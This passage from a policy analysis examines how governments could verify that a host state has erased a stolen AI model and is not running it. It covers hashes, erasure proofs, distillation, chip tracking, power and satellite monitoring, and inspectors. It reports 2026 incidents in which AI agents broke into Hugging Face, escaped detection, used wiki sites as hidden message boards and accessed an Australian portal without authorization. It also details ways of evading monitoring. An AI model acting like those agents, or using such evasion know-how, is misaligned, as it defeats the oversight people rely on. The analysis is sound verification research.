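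Handing the weights over to the United States would have the same defect. It would prove that the host had possessed the model, but a host that kept a copy could hand over a drive just as easily as one that didn't, so the handover should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a copy remains. The United States had the same doubt about the weapon drawings Libya handed over, though not about the centrifuges.

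Expulsion without deletion could make things worse. The model would then be in two countries, and the second might be less willing to give it up. If the host wanted to get rid of the system, outsiders should probably prefer that the host erase the weights rather than send them abroad.

A handover is still useful as a first step. A host that hands over the model can no longer deny having had it, whereas the Taliban deny sheltering al-Qaida. If the group has retrained the model, the developer can find out what it now does. Investigators can also compare the file with any system they find later.

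### Checking the surrendered file

A *cryptographic hash* would let inspectors confirm that the surrendered file is the stolen model without seeing the developer's own copy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one bit of the file produces an unrelated string. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

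The developer computes the hash of its reference copy and sends it to the inspectors. The inspectors compute the hash of the surrendered file on their own computer, since the host could program its own machines to display any string. If the two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. The method works only if the developer still has an unaltered reference copy and reports its hash honestly.

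If the hashes differ, the inspectors learn very little. Even brief retraining, which changes many of the weights slightly, changes the hash completely, and so does saving the same weights at a lower precision. The host could claim that a mismatched file was the stolen model after retraining, when it was some other model of little value. It could also hand over the untouched original, which would match, and keep the retrained version that the group had been using.

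Inspectors could resolve some of these cases by comparing the weights directly. Light retraining usually changes each weight only a little, so a retrained copy is much closer to the original than a separately trained model would be. But this comparison requires the developer's whole weight file, which the developer would be reluctant to give to foreign inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a similar problem, which is how governments could test each other's models without either side revealing its secrets. One possible solution is secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

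Inspectors could also use the hash to search the host's drives, with a program that computes the hash of every file and looks for a match. The search would find a forgotten backup, but not a copy that someone had encrypted, split into pieces or altered by even one bit.

### Proofs of erasure

Showing that a drive no longer holds the file is harder, because the host controls the drive and could program it to report that it is empty. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to verify erasure without trusting the device's own software. They designed it for small devices, such as sensors, that an attacker might have infected.

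The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its entire writable memory. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything it held to store it. The last piece of the data serves as a key, which the device uses to compute a short code from everything it has stored. The verifier computes the same code from its own copy of the data and compares the two. Because the key arrives last, the device cannot compute the code as the data comes in and discard the data along the way.

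For a large drive, the verifier could instead wait until the drive is full and then ask for randomly chosen blocks of the data. If the host keeps the one-terabyte model on a ten-terabyte drive, it has to discard a tenth of the random data, so each request has a 10 percent chance of hitting a missing block. Its chance of answering 100 requests correctly is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

This calculation assumes the verifier knows the drive's true capacity. Solid-state drives contain spare capacity that users cannot see. On a 16-terabyte drive, an extra 7 percent would be 1.12 terabytes, enough for the whole model. The host would have to rewrite the drive's internal software to use this space, which is difficult but probably possible for a government.

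The drive must also have no contact with other computers during the test, or it could pass the random data to a second machine and fetch the answers from there. Inspectors can put a single sensor or drive in a shielded box, but isolating a working data center with thousands of drives is much harder. Inspectors would probably have to remove the drives and test them on their own equipment.

The test also destroys everything else on the drive. If the data center held hospital or tax records as well as the stolen model, the host would have to copy those records elsewhere first, and the weights could be copied along with them. One more encrypted terabyte would be hard to notice among the backups. Inspectors could ask to examine the backups, but the host would have a legitimate reason to refuse, because they would contain its citizens' private records.

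### Destroying the drives

Shredding the drives avoids most of these technical problems. Once a drive is in small enough pieces, nobody can read it, whatever its true capacity or the software it ran. The AI chips' working memory also holds the weights while the model is running, but normally loses them soon after someone cuts the power.

Inspectors would still have to assume that the drives they watched going into the shredder were the ones that had held the model. They could reduce this doubt by recording serial numbers when they first arrived, keeping the drives under seal, and computing the hash of the file on each drive just before destroying the drive. If the hash matched the developer's, they would know they had destroyed a real copy.

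A host that has kept a copy elsewhere also loses almost nothing by shredding the other drives in front of cameras, since drives cost little compared with the model they hold. Its willingness to do so is therefore not strong evidence of good faith. It would lose much more by destroying the AI chips, because it could not run a hidden copy until it found more.

### Recognizing the model later

Suppose a system with similar abilities starts breaking into banks eight months after the shredding, and the host denies any connection with it. If investigators can exchange messages with the system, they can ask it and the reference copy the same unusual questions and compare the answers.

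Suppose they ask 100 questions on which an unrelated model has only a 10 percent chance of matching the reference copy's answer. Such a model would match on about ten, with a standard deviation of three. If the new system matches on 60, chance is not a plausible explanation.

But the new system may still be a different model. Someone could have trained it on the stolen model's answers. This technique, called *distillation*, reproduces some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. In late 2026 anonymous sources claimed that two Chinese companies had distilled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that similar outputs alone do not establish that one company trained its model on another's.

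Suppose a distilled model would match on an average of 50 of the 100 questions, with a standard deviation of five. Then 60 matches is only two standard deviations higher, and investigators could easily mistake one kind of model for the other. With 1,000 questions and the same rates, the gap would be more than six standard deviations. Investigators would still have to guess how closely a distilled model would match, which depends on its training.

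Developers can prepare for this problem by training a model to give fixed, odd answers to a few secret questions. A distilled model probably would not learn those answers, because whoever trained it would not have known to ask the questions. Heavy retraining may remove the answers, and the people running the system could block strange questions. Developers have to do this training before the theft.

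Distillation also leaves a gap in the pledge itself. A host could delete every copy of the stolen model's weights, keep a smaller model trained on its outputs, and truthfully claim that the original was gone. A careful pledge would therefore cover both the weights and any models trained on the system's outputs.

Even a conclusive match would not show that the host had lied. The original thieves may have kept a copy, or an engineer may have taken one when the group broke up. If the developer has published the weights, as some companies do, thousands of people may have them. Investigators also cannot perform the test unless someone runs the hidden copy where they can query it.

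### A copy on a drive nobody declared

Hashes, erasure proofs and shredders work only on devices that inspectors can reach, so they miss any copy on an undeclared drive.

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that one extra copy exists, and inspectors then wipe or shred every declared device. Let *c* be the chance that the extra copy, if there is one, was on a declared device. The chance that no copy remains is then 0.5 + 0.5 × *c*. If the host is honest but careless, the extra copy is probably an overlooked backup in the same data center, so *c* might be 0.8 and the chance that no copy remains would be 0.9. A host that intends to cheat knows which devices are on the list and will put the copy somewhere else, so *c* might be 0.02 and the chance that no copy remains would be only 0.51.

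Erasure therefore protects well against mistakes but very poorly against a host that deceives. It is still worth doing, because some hosts will be honest, and a forgotten backup is as dangerous as a hidden one if a thief finds it.

Research on AI treaties offers only limited help with the hidden copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking the computing a government has declared and showing that it has no undeclared computing as separate tasks. The paper's methods are for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A single drive, or the 13 chips that could hold the stolen model, falls far below that scale.

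Baker and colleagues also suggest whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary espionage, all of which could in principle expose one drive. But they note that the value of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A secret data center needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk, whereas one person can copy a terabyte in 17 minutes without accomplices.

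Scher and Thiergart consider the related problem of monitoring every running copy of a model, which they call difficult because the monitors have to know about all of them. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights from ever leaving a data center, and to watch that data center closely. This could work for a model that has been guarded since its developer trained it. But the thieves and the group that ran the stolen model have already had its weights, so guards who arrive after the host's announcement are too late to know where else the weights went.

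### Whether the host would know

An honest government might still not know whether a copy remained. It would be relying on what the group and the data center's staff told it, and on any records they had kept. Events in 2026 suggest that even a leading developer can take days to find out what its own agents have done.

According to Willison's summary of OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realizing that the agents were its own. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on one of its internal systems and began to investigate. It connected the two attacks only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

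The attorneys general describe the same events more harshly. They write that OpenAI did not know its agent had escaped, and worked out that its products were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it detected and investigated the unexpected behavior. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI did find a problem in its own systems, but Hugging Face had already reported the break-in. The attacker left many traces, as Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 of its actions.

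In early September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. Its officials had learned weeks earlier that agents had taken over a German site but had not disclosed it, according to Ittefaq (2026), which relayed reporting by Reuters. In June an OpenAI agent also gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI did not notify Australia until September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). The article does not make clear when OpenAI found out, so the company may have learned of the access late, delayed telling Australia, or both.

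To outsiders, a host that does not know about a copy looks much like one that is hiding it, just as a weak host looks like an unwilling one. A government that had only tolerated a group's servers would probably know less about them than OpenAI knew about its own servers.

However, these incidents are only indirect evidence about hidden copies. They show that OpenAI lost track of what its agents were doing, but not that it lost track of its model weights. A file on a guarded server may be easier to account for than agents that take thousands of actions.

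A host could also be wrong about copies abroad without lying, because another country's spies might have copied the weights from the group it harbors. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a scale developed by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Protection at that level can deter criminals but may not stop hackers backed by a state such as China. A group running a stolen model in a borrowed data center is likely to have weaker defenses than either company.

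An honest host's denial that a copy remains provides about as much evidence as the host's own search would. If the host would have only a 30 percent chance of knowing about a remaining copy, its denial should barely change an observer's estimate, and should change it even less if the host might also be lying.

Other governments would do better to ask for a statement the host can make truthfully. The host could list every device that has held the weights, everyone who has had access to them, and every transfer it knows about, with dates. Investigators could check the list against transfers they already know about but have not disclosed, as American agencies could have tested Sudan's information on militants.

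The host should also have to report any copy it found later. On 10 November the Australian government published recommendations that included mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behavior, and a pledge could extend this requirement to stray copies. Other governments would have to promise not to punish a prompt report. Otherwise the host might not disclose the copy, and no outsider would be there to confirm that it had been erased.

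## An AI system: checking whether it is still running

Other governments cannot confirm that a host has erased every copy of a stolen model, but they could try to confirm that no copy is running, mainly by monitoring computers. A copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running it involves chips, electricity and network traffic, which are harder to hide than a file.

The equipment can be small. At half a byte per weight, the trillion-weight model described earlier fits in a single server with eight AI chips. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens.

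Researchers designed most of the published methods to police large training runs in data centers that governments have declared, not to check whether a particular AI system is still running. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check computing on that scale: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and espionage. Scher and Thiergart focus mainly on locating AI chips and confirming that known chips are not training a large model. They rate the feasibility of many methods and estimate how long each would take to prepare, counting from late 2024.

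### Finding the chips

A chip registry would list every AI chip with its owner and location. Verifiers could check owners' reports against the makers' sales records, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible within a year, although they knew of no existing central registry.

The nearest public substitute comes from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). But it matched only 15 percent of the total to specific data centers, and at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

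A group can avoid a registry by buying smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, and the group in this example needs only eight. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip-tracking rules could exempt owners of small quantities. That exemption would make sense for policing large training runs, but it would also cover the group's server.

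Verifiers could also check a chip's location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart thought a version ready for use was two to four years away, partly because anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. The method also fails if the owner disconnects the chip from the internet.

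Companies have started using location checks sooner than that estimate suggests, though the checks may not be secure. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies what chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the number Epoch AI counted. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that don't comply.

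The US Congress may soon require something similar. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). A House committee's version from March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and on-site audits are one of several mechanisms that would count (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and it would apply equally to inspections in a host state.

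Location checks help find smuggled chips, but a sheltered model could run on a legally imported chip that is where its owner reported it. The check would then confirm only that the host's country contains AI chips, which verifiers probably knew already.

The group could also rent chips in another country. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop foreign companies from getting around chip export limits this way, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users, Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported. Such lists might help investigators find a group that rented under its own name. But the rule's licensing requirement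 begins at the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, or more than 90 eight-chip servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A group that rented one or two servers would be far below that threshold.

### Looking for heat and electricity

Verifiers can look for data centers from space without anyone's permission. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is often the best clue to what a building contains. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building would stand out, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

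Smaller sites are much harder to recognize. At 1 megawatt, the usual cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, the facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four that were smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10 megawatts rests mainly on that test. Intelligence agencies may be able to recognize smaller sites.

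Electricity records are another clue, because AI data centers draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and an AI system drawing 100 kilowatts would resemble millions of other customers in the United States alone. A host could also run the chips on a generator or, if the state owns the electricity company, easily alter the records. Records would be more useful in a country that already collects them for its own reasons. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

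The two 2025 reports differ somewhat on satellites. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite images as highly feasible within a year, but warn that they are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined government could put a data center underground or under water. Sensors near a suspected underground site could detect vibration from its fans and compressors, but verifiers would first need to know where to put them.

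### Inside a declared data center

If the host admits inspectors to the data center where the group ran the model, their simplest option is to count the chips, compare the serial numbers with a list, and install cameras and seals so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart rate chip counts as highly feasible within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

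A host can cheat by removing equipment before the inspectors arrive, since a server fits easily in a van. It can also build a room that is not on the plans. The IAEA deals with the risk of hidden rooms by checking the design of nuclear plants during construction, but here the data center is already built.

To check what chips are doing, rather than just count them, Baker and colleagues suggest *network taps*, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. A computer that both sides trust would compare the sample with the work the host had declared. Taps are less useful if the host encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. They also work better for large jobs than for small ones. Training a large model on thousands of chips sends huge amounts of data between servers, but if a model fits in one server, nearly all its traffic stays inside. A tap outside that server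 would capture little except questions going in and answers coming out. To capture more, engineers would have to redesign hardware next to the chips.

Nobody seems to have used taps for this purpose in the field. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "schematic design" for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. It leaves the problem of undeclared computers to other work.

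Verifiers could also re-run samples of the declared work. The host keeps a log of what each server did, including the model, the inputs and the results. The verifiers pick parts of the log at random, repeat them on trusted computers and compare the results. If the host had run the stolen model but logged a permitted one, the results would not match the log. The host might try to fake results it had never computed, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this. To keep the host's data secret, the verifiers would also need a data center that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

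Sampling could work quite well against a small violation if the verifiers took enough samples. Suppose the data center has 1,000 servers, one of them runs the stolen model all month, and every false entry in its log produces a mismatch. If the verifiers re-run 100 randomly chosen server-hours, they have about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of picking at least one false entry. Re-running 3,000 server-hours, which is less than half a percent of the month's work, raises the chance to about 95 percent.

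However, the host could falsely log the server as idle, leaving no work to re-run. Baker and colleagues would use power meters to catch this. A server running a large model uses far more power than an idle one, so the readings should roughly match an honest log. But a single meter for a building with 1,000 busy servers would read about 10 megawatts. If the verifiers can predict that reading only to within 2 percent, the uncertainty is 200 kilowatts, enough to hide 20 servers. A meter on every server would avoid most of this problem, but someone would have to install and secure 1,000 meters.

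The last technical method uses security features built into the chips. A chip could run only approved system software and sign a record of each job, or it could stop working unless an inspecting body renewed its license. Verifiers would then see directly what each chip had done. Licensing might also disable undeclared chips.

Some of these features already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute has used one version in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI models without exposing confidential data. But the chips' owner would be a government with physical access and plenty of time, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the features on current chips would withstand tampering by such an owner. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing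 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take at least two years. A tamper-proof box around existing chips might be quicker, taking one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Engineers can fit the boxes only to chips that someone has found.

### People who would know

Getting information from people requires less new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well the programs would work. Employees would be shown some of their employer's declarations in confidence, and would meet verifiers regularly in person so that the employer could not easily silence them. Verifiers could also offer anonymity and rewards, and interview staff separately to look for inconsistent answers.

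Intelligence agencies can approach people without the host's cooperation, but other governments would then have to trust an agency that will not show its evidence, as with al-Qaida in Afghanistan.

These methods work best when many people share a secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government that trained a large model in secret would probably need hundreds of people too. But a group might need only three people to keep a stolen model running on one server: one to maintain it, one to use it and one to provide the room. The host could choose people with strong reasons to stay loyal, and rehearse their answers with them.

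Whistleblowers in such a country would also take much greater risks than those at an American company. A reward would mean little to someone whose family the host could arrest, so any serious program would need a way to get families out.

### What changes when the target is one known model

Some of the methods do not help in this case. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could not be combined for a large training run, but each could still run a model that answers users' questions. That is a good compromise if governments want to prevent training and allow ordinary use. But a stolen model has already been trained, so it could easily run inside one of these groups.

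The amount of monitoring needed also grows. Verifiers looking for large training runs can ignore small clusters of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers the related problem of stopping people from using existing models for forbidden research, and proposes automatic checks on prompts and responses. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, the paper concludes that these checks would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

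A group can also run a stolen model intermittently. A large training run occupies its chips for months, but the group might use the model for one hour a week and switch off the server whenever inspectors enter the country.

Baker and colleagues think only on-chip features and network taps might work for small deployments, by keeping a model's weights encrypted except on monitored chips. That would come too late for a model someone has already stolen.

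In other respects, the verifiers' task is easier. They can test a suspect server against a reference copy, so they don't need to judge whether an unfamiliar system is dangerous. They also know where to start, because the host has admitted which data center the group used, and they may know some of the group's members and suppliers.

The host could also switch off every AI chip the group had used and let inspectors seal the racks, a cruder method that would be too expensive to apply to a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt. A sealed rack that draws no power is not running anything, and inspectors can confirm this with a meter and a camera, without seeing any confidential data. Losing the use of a data center with 100 servers would be a modest loss for the host compared with severe sanctions.

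Verifiers could therefore become fairly confident about the declared data center within months if the host cooperates, but they would remain much less sure about chips the host had never declared.

### One server, a hundred or ten thousand

When a search for undeclared chips finds nothing, how much that should reassure an observer depends on how large a hidden operation would be. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is off. Outsiders then search for a year using satellites, whatever electricity data they can get, and reports from people who would know, and they find nothing.

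All the detection probabilities here are illustrative. The probability of detection through satellites and electricity data is 0.02 for one server, 0.2 for 100 servers and 0.95 for 10,000. The figure for 10,000 servers assumes that the host has not tried hard to hide them. Three people know about the single server, 20 about the 100 servers and 300 about the 10,000, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling an outsider during the year. The last column uses the earlier formula for an unsuccessful search.

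| Hidden operation | Power | Detection by satellites and electricity data | Detection with informants added | Chance that the system is off after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server (8 chips) | 10 kilowatts | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 100 servers (800 chips) | 1 megawatt | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 servers (80,000 chips) | 100 megawatts | 0.95 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Each row assumes that the observer knows how large the operation would be. But a host that wanted to cheat would choose the size, and would probably choose a small one. Suppose the observer thinks that the system, if still running, has an 80 percent chance of being on one server, a 15 percent chance of being on 100 and a 5 percent chance of being on 10,000. After the search, the chance that the system is off rises only from 50 to 58 percent.

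The search is much better at ruling out large operations than small ones. The chance that the system is running on 10,000 servers falls from 2.5 percent to almost zero, and the chance that it is on 100 servers falls from 7.5 to 2.5 percent. The chance that it is running on one server barely changes, from 40 to 39 percent.

Outsiders may therefore be able to be confident only that the system is not running on a large scale. This is still useful, because 10,000 servers can do about 10,000 times as much work as one. The search could reassure a government that fears thousands of simultaneous attacks on its banks, but it should give very little reassurance to one that fears a single well-chosen attack or advice on building a weapon.

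The result depends heavily on the informants. If the three people around a single server are completely loyal, the chance of detecting it is 0.02, so the search would hardly change the observer's estimate. Outsiders would probably gain more by persuading one of the three to talk than by buying better satellite images.

Outsiders could also watch for the system's activity. If it attacks computers abroad, the victims may notice and compare it with the reference copy. But if a group used it only to write software or plan operations, on a server with no internet connection, outsiders would have nothing to detect.

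### Who could do the checking

The developer knows the stolen model best. It has the reference copy, can write the test questions, and may recognize patterns in the model's behavior during an attack. But it would be a poor judge, because it might want to play down the theft if it had been careless, and it might face lawsuits over whatever the model did. The host would also suspect an American company's engineers of working for American intelligence.

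Rival governments have the best sources and the strongest reason to look hard. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear weapons sites. Those inspections were mutual, whereas a small host state would have to admit a stronger rival's officials without gaining the right to inspect the rival in return.

An international body would be easier for the host to accept. The IAEA has experienced inspectors, but its authority covers nuclear material, and there seems to be no similar body for AI. Governments would have to create one or give the job to an existing organization, and Baker and colleagues warn that third parties may take longer to set up. Third parties also lack the intelligence sources of major states, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

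Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Governments could divide the rest of the work similarly. The developer would supply the test questions and the reference copy's hash, and intelligence agencies would suggest places to visit. Inspectors from countries the host had approved would visit the sites and publish a finding. These inspectors would need the right to choose some sites themselves, or a hostile agency could send them only to places it wanted to learn about.

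Even a host that had kept its pledge would have reasons to refuse. Its data center might also handle military work or its citizens' records. It might fear that a foreign network tap was meant for spying. It might also worry about air strikes, since a list of its AI data centers would also be a list of targets. American and Soviet leaders accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, but a weak host would lack their ability to retaliate.

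The host might also have smuggled chips. If inspectors counted its chips and recorded their serial numbers, they might discover that it had broken American export controls, and the host could be punished for a violation unrelated to the pledge. Unless the United States promised in advance not to punish the smuggling, a host that had shut the system down might still turn inspectors away, and outsiders would probably take the refusal as a sign that the system was still running.

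Some of the other fears are easier to reduce. The host's officials could accompany the inspectors everywhere, as host governments have done in nuclear inspections. Tests could run on isolated computers and reveal only whether the stolen model was present. Both sides could take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices to look for hidden functions. These measures would not reassure a host that feared air strikes, because the inspectors would still have to know where the data centers were.

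In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel might be useful at the start of a case. If a bank in Shanghai and a hospital in Ohio suffered similar attacks, officials could use it to compare evidence and ask whether either country recognized the system. Each could also tell the other that an attack had come from a stolen model, not from its government, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

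However, a channel for messages gives nobody a right to inspect anything. It is more like the direct telephone line that Turkey and Syria set up in 1998 than the UN observers in Pakistan. If the host were a third country, it would not take part in the channel and would have no duty to answer questions raised there. The United States and China could still jointly press it to admit inspectors, and few small states would find it easy to refuse both. If the host were China or a close partner of either country, the two governments would use the channel to exchange accusations and denials, and another party would have to search for the chips.
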